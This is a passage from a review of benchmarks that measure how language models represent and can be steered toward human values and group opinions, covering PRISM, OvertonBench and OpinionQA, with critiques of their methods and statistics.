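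| Accuracy (%) | ValuePrism, Llama | ValuePrism, Qwen | OpinionQA, Llama | OpinionQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Trained on answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Trained on ValuePrism's explanations | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

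For comparison, the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 76.5% and 66.3% without any training on these datasets. An earlier method, which combines Llama 3 8B with a pool of specialised models, scored 63.3% on ValuePrism.

On ValuePrism, a "correct" answer is one that agrees with GPT-4. Training on these answers can teach a model how values bear on actions, but it can also teach GPT-4's labelling patterns. Only 15.9% of the correct answers were "neither". When Zhang and colleagues gave the three possible answers equal weight, GPT-4.1 without this training scored 72.3%, against 71.9% for the best trained model. Some of the trained models' lead without this weighting may therefore come from having learned that "neither" is rare. Zhang and colleagues describe the explanations as human-written, but according to Sorensen and colleagues, GPT-4 generated them along with the labels.

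The written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how the trained model uses a value. Zhang and colleagues gave the reasoning to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the value or group hidden, and asked which answer it implied. For Llama after reinforcement learning, the implied answer matched the model's actual answer in 77.3% of ValuePrism cases and 70.3% of OpinionQA cases, compared with about 96% on both for GPT-4.1. They read 20 of the mismatches and found that the reasoning in every one included considerations on both sides. Including both sides may be a welcome kind of pluralism, but it doesn't show which consideration decided the answer.

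*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the target specifies a level between 0 and 1 for each of up to six values. It adapts two existing datasets. One contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies. Three annotators had each linked these replies to care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The other, HelpSteer2, contains pairs of replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity.

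In few-shot comparative regression, the model receives five similar examples with their scores, then scores all the candidate replies on each value. A formula, rather than the model, picks the reply closest to the target. If the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority, a reply that scores 0.8 for care and 0.6 for authority is at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63. A reply that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is at √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51, so the formula picks the second.

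Choosing between two replies at random would be right half the time. Over all possible targets, the method was right in 55% to 56% of cases with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. With a 70-billion-parameter model and repeated sampling, it reached 68.4% on HelpSteer2 but only 58.9% on the moral questions. Describing the target to that model in words gave 57.2% and 54.8% respectively, and Kaleido did only slightly better than chance. The labels probably explain part of the low accuracy. If no annotator linked a reply to authority, the reply counts as exactly neutral on authority, though the annotators may simply not have thought of it.

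Models given the target in words did notably worse when it called for the lowest level of every value, while the scoring methods did about equally well with the lowest and highest levels. So a model may be able to recognise an uncaring reply and still tend not to choose it.

### Instructions to favour a value

Tests on newer models measure how far a named value moves their own free-text answers. This requires a way to score how strongly a text expresses a value, and direct ratings by language models turn out to be unstable. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, asked several models to rate the same texts from −10 to 10 and found that the sign flipped between models for 48% of them. They therefore had models compare texts in pairs, and fitted a strength θ to each text so that text i ranks above text j with probability

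e^θ(i) / (e^θ(i) + e^θ(j))

A judge model scores a new reply by ranking it among texts of known strength. With ranking, the sign of the score still flipped for 29% of texts, but agreement with human labels improved.

Kim and colleagues then told ten models to reject or support each of 32 values, slightly or strongly, while answering 500 questions. The models fell into three groups:

- Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet were weakly steerable and hardly moved when told to reject benevolence or universalism.
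- Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 were moderately steerable, with clearer shifts towards a value than away from it.
- Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 were strongly steerable and moved a long way in both directions. Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own place here needs some caution.

The results also varied by value. Conformity barely moved in either direction, hedonism was easier to raise than to lower, and security started so high that it had little room to rise. These differences are better evidence of what the models will write than of what they have learned.

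Combined instructions are more revealing than single ones because they show that the models do not process each instruction separately. When Kim and colleagues asked for two similar values, the effects roughly added up, but with two opposed values the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. With five values at once, the one they asked for most strongly dominated. Conformity could even fall when they asked for mild support for it alongside strong support for universalism.

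In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) paired values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, because real decisions often force people to choose between values. They wrote 36 scenario templates, such as a dispute over mass surveillance that pits security against self-direction. GPT-4o expanded these into 1,440 questions and scored the replies of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's scores agreed with those of three students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

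Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts than on a standard values questionnaire for all ten models, and universalism ranked lower for eight. Prompts to argue for one side or the other, for instance as a security official or a civil-rights activist, moved the target value in the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

In the most direct test, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were prompted to treat one value as their "single supreme principle". That value then ranked first in all 20 combinations of model and value. It had already ranked first in two of them before the prompt, but power rose from ninth place in one model and tenth in the other.

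This perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. The prompt named and defined the value, so general instruction-following would produce the same result.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the preferences that models already expressed also limited how far instructions could steer them. When asked for a favourable assessment of power or conformity, the models were still slightly critical on average. All ten models gave neutral or favourable replies on average even when asked to criticise universalism or self-direction. Every model gave more priority to security and less to hedonism when told to make an immediate, binding choice.

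### Effects on the values that the prompt leaves out

Values that a prompt doesn't name provide a better test, because Schwartz's circle predicts how their scores should change. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that it valued power, and its power score rose by 0.55 on a six-point scale. The prompt didn't include achievement, which is next to power on the circle, or universalism, which is opposite it, but achievement rose by 0.49 and universalism fell by 1.10.

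Their benchmark also avoids labels based on a model's or an annotator's opinion. It contains 520 replies to real questions from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and the value labels come from the responses of 681 people. An average of 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, then filled in a standard values questionnaire. A reply is labelled with power, for example, if its ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters value power.

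Although this standard is demanding, a correlation of that size in either direction arises by chance about 4% of the time with 46 raters. Roughly 220 of the 5,200 combinations of reply and value would therefore pass even if none were related. In fact 549 passed, so the scores mix real associations with a fair number of accidental ones.

Han and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards all ten values in turn, and averaging the changes in their results by distance from the target shows roughly this pattern:

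| Steps from the target on the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.23 | −0.18 |

Part of the pattern could come from the scoring. Han and colleagues subtract the model's average rating from every score, but this shifts all ten values equally, so it can't explain why achievement rose while universalism fell. Overlap between items is a more serious problem. One reply about loneliness, which recommends getting back in touch with old friends and colleagues, correlates with both power and achievement, so rating such a reply higher raises both scores. The drop in universalism is more convincing because it is harder to explain by the scoring.

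Other results clearly don't fit the pattern. Steering towards benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08. Steering towards security raised self-direction, its opposite in the table, by 0.84, more than it raised security. Most of the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested favour benevolence, security and self-direction without any steering. A prompt that names one socially approved value may make GPT-4o express all the approved values more strongly. This would look like a shared structure, but it wouldn't be the one that psychologists find in people.

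Han and colleagues give evidence for distrusting labels that record which value a text seems to express. They took texts from two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, and asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the ValueNet texts and 10% of the FULCRA texts appealed to people who held the value on the label. The two methods measure somewhat different things. A sentence about a boy who wants to impress his parents at baseball does express achievement, even if ambitious adults don't see themselves in it. But a tester who wants to know how people with a value think needs labels based on which texts those people find similar to their own thoughts. This matters for ValueFlow, which draws on ValueNet for its Schwartz values.

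When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies expressing particular values, only 11.25% of the replies matched the intended value. Asked to express the value of power in a reply to someone who felt lonely, it recommended making influential connections to gain social standing. This is a caricature of the value, but a model grading the reply could easily reward it. ValuePrism is open to the same problem because GPT-4 wrote its labels and people only approved them. If the tested model and the model that grades or writes labels had learned the same caricature from similar training text, they would agree and the tested model would score well.

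The benchmark can also test prompts that don't name a value. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o persona prompts that stated only an age group, and compared its answers with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. In the survey, people over 80 scored 0.83 lower on stimulation than people aged 20 to 39, but GPT-4o's personas for those two groups differed by only 0.11. GPT-4o could apply a value when given its definition, but was much worse at inferring the values typical of an age group.

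### Finding the relevant value in a profile

A user's profile may contain hundreds of facts, of which only one or two bear on a given question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could find them. A reward model scores replies, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The test combined 18 value profiles, based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or wordy. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4o wrote replies with opposing stances and different styles.

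The best model preferred the right reply in 42% of cases with no information about the user, about 75% with the full profile of about 200 statements, and more than 99% with only the relevant facts. The last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under that condition. The gap of about 25 points between the full profile and the relevant facts still shows that a model can apply a value when it is pointed out but miss it among other information.

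When one reply matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favoured style when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the length of the value profile was not the cause.

A perfect score on the full profile would mostly show reading comprehension, because the profile includes the statement that determines the answer. A test of value representation would remove that statement and check whether the model could infer, for example, the user's view on abortion from the profile's remaining statements about religion and authority.

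### Similar accuracy from different decisions

All of these tests score final answers, and two models can get the same score even if they weigh the facts differently. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tried to measure how closely a model's weighing of the facts matches an organisation's. They coded 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights for 45 features, such as delays and access to a lawyer, and estimated how much weight each feature had in the court's decisions and in those of ten models. Their measure of similarity is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

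In the court cases, accuracy was a good guide to the match in weights, with a correlation of 0.85. In a second study, five models judged 600 past loan applicants, half of them good risks and half bad. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and was right 52.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good and was right 48.3% of the time. Both scores are close to chance, since a lender could be right half the time on this sample by rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. The example is a good reason to look beyond total accuracy, but it doesn't show that total accuracy would hide such a large difference between two competent models.

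Weller and Barkett also described the organisation's weights to the models in words. This raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity from −0.21 to about 0.70 in the court cases, but no model rose above 0.21 in the loan cases. The lender's past decisions gave noticeable weight to sex, marital status and being a foreign worker, and the models resisted adopting those weights. Their low similarity therefore partly reflects a tendency to avoid discriminating and may also reflect a failure to represent the lender's policy. The loan data alone can't separate the two.

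## Conversation ratings and coverage of viewpoints

Labels such as "honesty opposes this lie" require someone to decide in advance which values matter. Researchers can avoid that step by asking people to rate chatbots' replies and recording who the raters are. The ratings show which replies different people prefer and, if the study is suitably designed, whose views a reply leaves out.

### PRISM

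For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries in late 2023. The participants included samples matched to the US and UK censuses, but the group as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

In an initial survey, the participants gave their age, religion, education and similar details, described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI system, and scored the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Each then held about six conversations, two on any topic, two on a topic that reflected their values, and two on a subject that divided their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the highest-rated model continued the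 conversation.

Which model ranked highest depended on who rated the models and what they talked about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and badly in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the order of the top ten also changed across random samples of 100 participants.

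Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. Each group picked the model with the highest average rating among its members, and the researchers calculated how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. Groups of American men chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative groups. All-white groups of 100 did slightly better than representative ones for the US sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members, so a minority can be worse off even when the average improves. Even the most popular model was a US participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

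### Profiles and ratings

PRISM links each rating to the participant's survey answers, so a researcher can test whether a model uses information about a person. The researcher gives the model one participant's survey answers and asks it to predict which reply that participant preferred. As controls, the researcher repeats the task with no survey answers and with another participant's answers. If another participant's answers improve the predictions just as much, the model is not using anything specific to the person.

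Participants also happened to ask some of the same questions. One cluster of near-identical messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. People in such clusters still preferred different replies, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement.

PRISM is much less useful for comparing countries. The US and UK samples make up a large part of its 1,500 participants, and even an equal split across 75 countries would put only 20 in each, with a standard error of 11 percentage points on a 50% share. Most participants also rated replies to their own questions, so a difference between two regions may reflect what people there asked about.

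The ratings also mix style with values. Longer replies, numbered lists and a closing question raised ratings. Line breaks, disclaimers about being an AI and, above all, refusals lowered them. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation, but they exclude features that are harder to count, such as tone and clarity. The survey doesn't separate style from values either, since the qualities that people called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

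One remedy is to collect raters' reasons in a more usable form. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, paired contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the replies. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that had not been used to produce them. A researcher can read the criteria to see whether people disliked a reply because it was long-winded or because it dismissed their religion.

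### Community Alignment

Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. If someone writes about struggling with a loss and all four replies are secular, their rating can't show that they would have preferred one that drew on their faith. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens and built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, to avoid it.

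| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |

Community Alignment covers far fewer countries but averages about 720 people in each. When ten people choose among the same replies to the same prompt, they can't be disagreeing because they asked different questions. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

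To find out whether models offer enough variety, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests. The replies differed along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but the English replies of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

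When the researchers drew four replies to the same request from one model, the set contained a traditional reply only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When they instead asked for all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The instruction didn't name either kind of value, so the models had to supply that content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned about these values but leave them out by default.

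This is good evidence, though it relies on GPT-4o to decide which replies counted as traditional. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, so it is a reasonable judge of which value a reply was meant to express. That agreement doesn't show that traditional people would recognise the reply as their own view.

### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues put that question to the people who hold each view. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses ordinary people's votes to estimate the Overton window, which is the set of reasonable answers to a question. It then measures how much of the window a reply covers.

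1. The researchers chose 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from an earlier study of perceived slant in chatbots. The other 45 come from PRISM and include "Is piracy theft?" and "Are there aliens?"
2. They recruited 1,208 people in the US, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person wrote short answers to three of the questions.
3. For each question, the participant read replies from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each one represented their perspective. This produced 28,992 ratings.
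4. The participant voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.
5. An algorithm grouped participants who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
6. A reply covers a viewpoint if the mean rating from its holders is at least 4. The model's score on the question is the share of viewpoints that its reply covers.

Grouping by votes avoids using a model to judge which opinions are alike. The groups also fit people's own judgements fairly well. Participants approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

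Gun control shows how the score works. The algorithm found six viewpoints on whether the government should tighten gun laws or protect broad rights to own guns. Suppose that a reply represents the people who want stricter laws, who make up 61% of participants, and those who accept some regulation but affirm gun rights, who make up 5%. It covers two viewpoints out of six:

unweighted score = 2/6 = 0.33

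weighted score = 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66

The unweighted score counts every viewpoint equally, as the definition of Overton pluralism does. The weighted score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, so leaving out a rare view lowers it only slightly. OpenAI's o4-mini received these two scores on the gun question, and the other seven models received 0 on both.

### Scores and reference points

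Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' average scores ranged from 0.350 to 0.417, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise as 0.35 to 0.41. Only Gemma 3, which scored lowest, differed reliably from the average.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Gemma 3 27B, the lowest model | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
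| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The pooled row counts a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covers it. On an average question, about 31% of viewpoints were not covered by any model. Every model did better than a reply that covers a single viewpoint. But under the weighted score, seven of the eight did worse than a reply that represents only the largest group.

The ranking also depended on the subject. On the political questions o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest. On the PRISM questions DeepSeek V3 was first and o4-mini second to last.

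Many of the viewpoints were held by very few participants. Each question had about 60 participants and, on average, between seven and ten viewpoints. The mixed position on gun control, at 5%, was held by three people. On firing government workers, the algorithm found 19 viewpoints. The four that o4-mini covered included 71% of participants, which leaves about 17 people for the other 15. Many of those 15 must have been held by one person, whose rating alone decides whether the reply covers the viewpoint. The pooled score is especially sensitive to this noise, because a small group has eight chances to give a high rating. The weighted score is steadier, but it mostly measures how well a reply serves large groups.

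### Representation and balance

None of the seven leading models was counted as covering even the view that gun laws should be stricter, though all of them could very likely have reported that many Americans hold it. The rating question may explain this. Participants rate how far a response represents their perspective, so someone who wants stricter laws may give a 3 to a reply that spends a third of its length on that view and the rest on others. A reply could therefore meet the original definition of Overton pluralism by including every reasonable answer and still score 0.

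Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) make this objection in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, arguing that the original wording often favours a reply that takes one side over one that presents several. They train models to write replies with several perspectives, so they stand to gain from a different measure, but the gun-control scores support their point.

In the earlier study of slant, people compared pairs of replies and judged which way they leaned politically. Across the seven models included in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to be perceived as less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. The model with the highest coverage of political views, o4-mini, was the second most slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while omitting minority views. Another possibility is that people feel represented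 by replies that take their side. With only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so this one only weakly supports either explanation.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but in practice they use a slightly different test, the mean rating. If five people who hold a view rate a reply 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the mean of 3.4 is too low for the view to count as covered.

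### The automated judge and newer models

Collecting thousands of new ratings for every model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. Gemini received each participant's written answer and their ratings of the other seven replies to the question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the mean of those seven ratings as the prediction gave an average error of 0.70, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how generously the person rates.

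The reported rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores overstates how well the automated judge reproduces the human ranking. Each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Much of the gap is due to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge placed first and people placed seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68.

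Scores for newer models therefore need to be read with caution. On the political questions, the judge scored Grok 4 at 0.348, GPT-5.1 at 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. In June 2026, Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed only the original eight models on the project's website.

Fu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on all 60 questions, but with a different judge and rating question, so their scores can't be compared with the original ones. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated whether each reply contained at least one clear perspective that matched the participant's view. When prompted to consider several perspectives, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, while Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, scored 0.394 under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 surely has much more information about public opinion than Llama does, so a lack of it is probably not the main thing holding its score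 down. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it called for historical, technical, ethical and similar angles on the topic, which are not the same as the positions people hold.

### Unknown, left out or badly stated

A view may be missing from the OvertonBench score because the model has no information about it, because it has the information but doesn't mention the view, or because it states the view in a way that its holders reject. The benchmark gives the same result in all three cases, though only the first would count against value representation in any simple sense.

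Asking the question in two ways would separate the first two. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) contains suitable wording. One version of a prompt asks for the model's "take" on a question, and another asks it to map out the range of opinions. Neither should name the missing view, because then the model could repeat it. The replies should also be longer than the 150 words allowed in that study, since that limit would make it hard to describe six positions on gun control, let alone 19 on government workers.

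To detect bad wording, the researcher would take the model's statement of each view from the longer reply and show it, by itself, to people who hold that view. The results would point to different explanations:

| Explanation | Reply to the plain question | Reply to a request for the range of views | Holders' rating of the statement by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the view | View missing | View missing | Nothing to rate |
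| The model knows it but leaves it out | View missing | View present | High |
| The model states it badly | View present | View present | Low |
| The model states it well among many others | View present | View present | High, but the full reply rates low |

Fu and colleagues describe the problem in the last row. A model can also leave a view out by default and state it badly on request. The view would then be missing from the plain reply, and its holders would give the requested statement a low rating. The researcher should check the longer list for validity as well as coverage. OvertonBench's viewpoints are a limited standard for this, since they all come from people in the US and nobody removed any for being unreasonable.

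If a view is missing even from the longer list, the model may still recognise it. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests this kind of ability by having models count the opinions in a text, match restated opinions and identify which side an argument supports. If the model also failed to recognise the view, that would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't know it. With an open model, a researcher can also search the training text, as *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does for the OLMo models. The model would have to work out for itself any view that never appears there, though it may not have learned every view that does.

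So far, the evidence mostly suggests that models leave out viewpoints they know, rather than lacking knowledge of them. The rise from 15% to 60% in traditional replies is one example. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits crowd responses into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's beliefs. Learning a user's opinion doesn't remove information from a model, so the model must have been able to express the views that disappeared. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, the small OLMo 2 1B generally covered more topics than GPT-4.1, which would be very strange if coverage measured knowledge.

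There is much less evidence about whether models state these views in a form that their holders accept. A model can also give a range of opinions with very little understanding, since newspapers and encyclopedias summarise the usual positions on gun control. A harder test would be to ask participants in each viewpoint group about a new proposal, such as compulsory locked storage for guns, and have the model predict their answers from its own statement of their view.

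## Survey tests: describing a group's opinions and answering as its members

Polling organisations ask thousands of people the same question and publish how many in each group gave each answer. A researcher can compare a model with those figures in two ways. In *estimation*, the model states what share of a group would give each answer. In *emulation*, the model answers as individual members of the group, and the researcher counts its answers. Both methods produce a set of shares that can be compared with the poll's using the same distance formula, but a model may do well at one method and badly at the other.

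### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The first large benchmarks of this kind used emulation. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter.

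They scored the results with the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale. One model always gives the next option, "A fair amount", and another always gives the last, "Not at all". Both have a total variation distance of 1 from the group. The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps the answers would have to move, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. With W for this distance and N for the number of options, the score for each question is:

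alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

Without a persona prompt, all nine models matched the American public's opinions less closely than any of the 60 groups did. Most were about as far from the public's opinions as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They indicated the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's opinions, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched less well than the others.

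The scoring rule made steering look better than it was. For each question, Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever of the three prompts brought the model closest to the group. The best of three attempts will often beat a single unprompted answer even if the prompts only shift the answers at random. A fairer control would use prompts that name the wrong group and also keep the best of three.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For six countries, they asked an Anthropic model, "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" Overall, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the country named in the prompt.

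The model's answers to single questions could still be badly wrong. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. The model was overconfident and also favored the less common answer, so spreading its probabilities more evenly would not have been enough to correct it.

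### Three ways to read a model's distribution

Both benchmarks relied on the probabilities of option letters, and some models gave nearly all the probability to one letter. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99%. This could mean that the model had a crude picture of public opinion, or that the probabilities were a poor way to find out what it had learned. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods:

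1. The researcher reads the model's probability for each option letter as its next token. If the researcher asked the question many times at the standard sampling setting, the answers would come out in these proportions.
2. The model writes a sequence of 30 letters, as if 30 people had answered, and the researcher counts them.
3. The model states a percentage for each option. This is estimation, because the model doesn't have to produce any individual answers.

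Meister and colleagues compared next-token probabilities, sequences and stated percentages on a question with a known answer. They told GPT-4 how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the next-token probability of heads should be 0.7. GPT-4's next-token probabilities were far from the bias it was given, while its sequences and stated percentages were much closer.

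The prompt gave GPT-4 the correct probability, so a lack of information can't explain its failure. Low scores on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA are therefore poor evidence that the models knew little about the groups.

A sequence of 30 letters also differs from 30 separate interviews because the model has the earlier letters in its context when it generates each new one. GPT-4's probability of heads changed from one position to the next. It may have been balancing the totals as it went, which independent respondents could not do.

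### The gap between describing and sampling

Meister and colleagues then tested five models on three sets of questions. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and collected a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a *New York Times* list. The models received either a persona prompt or the same prompt plus the group's real answers to five related questions. The table gives the total variation distance from the group's answers, averaged over both prompts and all three sets.

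| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Next-token probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| Equal split between the options | 0.363 | | | |

All five models described the groups' opinions better than they sampled from them. Meister and colleagues call the difference the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*:

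gap = (error of the sequence / error of the stated percentages) − 1

For GPT-4, this is 0.278/0.229 − 1 = 0.21, or 21%. The next-token probabilities did worse than an equal split, which requires no information about anyone.

A small gap doesn't always mean that a model performs well. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because its stated percentages were the least accurate, not because its sequences were especially good.

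Chance also contributes to the gap. Even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If a model drew 30 answers at random from GPT-4's stated percentages, the two errors would combine to roughly √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.26. That would account for about half of GPT-4's gap, but less than a third of Opus's.

People who did the same task for the American questions and the books had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.219 for Opus's. Meister and colleagues do not find the models' lower error very encouraging, because earlier research shows that people are bad at judging the views of the opposite political party, and people's guesses would not be an acceptable substitute for a survey.

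The books are the most revealing set for the question of value representation. Training text is full of reports on what Republicans and Democrats think about guns or abortion, but it probably contains little about which of them would read a particular novel. The model would have to work that out from what it has learned about the groups. Naming the group helped greatly on the political questions but not on the books:

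| Error of stated percentages | No group named | Group named | Group named, with five real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Opus, OpinionQA | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4, books | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 |
| Opus, books | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 |

An equal split would have had an error of 0.223 on the books, and no model did better with a persona prompt alone, by any of the three methods. For example, the models overestimated how keen Democrats were to read. On average, 25% of simulated Democrats were very likely to read a given book, compared with 12% of real ones. Adding the five real answers brought Opus's error back to about what it had been when the prompt named no group.

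The book ratings are noisy because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. Even an estimate that exactly matched the wider group would differ from such small samples by around 0.15, which leaves little room to beat an equal split. But this noise doesn't explain why naming the group made Opus's estimates worse.

The OpinionQA results with real answers are more promising. Meister and colleagues chose examples on related topics whose answers were distributed differently, so that a model couldn't do well by copying them. Opus still improved from 0.238 to 0.146. It may have inferred something about the group from the group's other answers, or it may only have learned how far real answers tend to spread out.

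A later benchmark of behavioural science tasks, *BehaviorBench* (2026), also found that stated percentages tended to be more accurate than simulated answers, and that models good at one were usually good at the other. The main exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating individuals and last at stating percentages. Which of the two a model does better therefore depends on its training.

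### Base models and post-trained models

Meister and colleagues compared only post-trained models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training produces the gap by comparing three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic issues from a September 2019 Pew survey. The targets were the public as a whole and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

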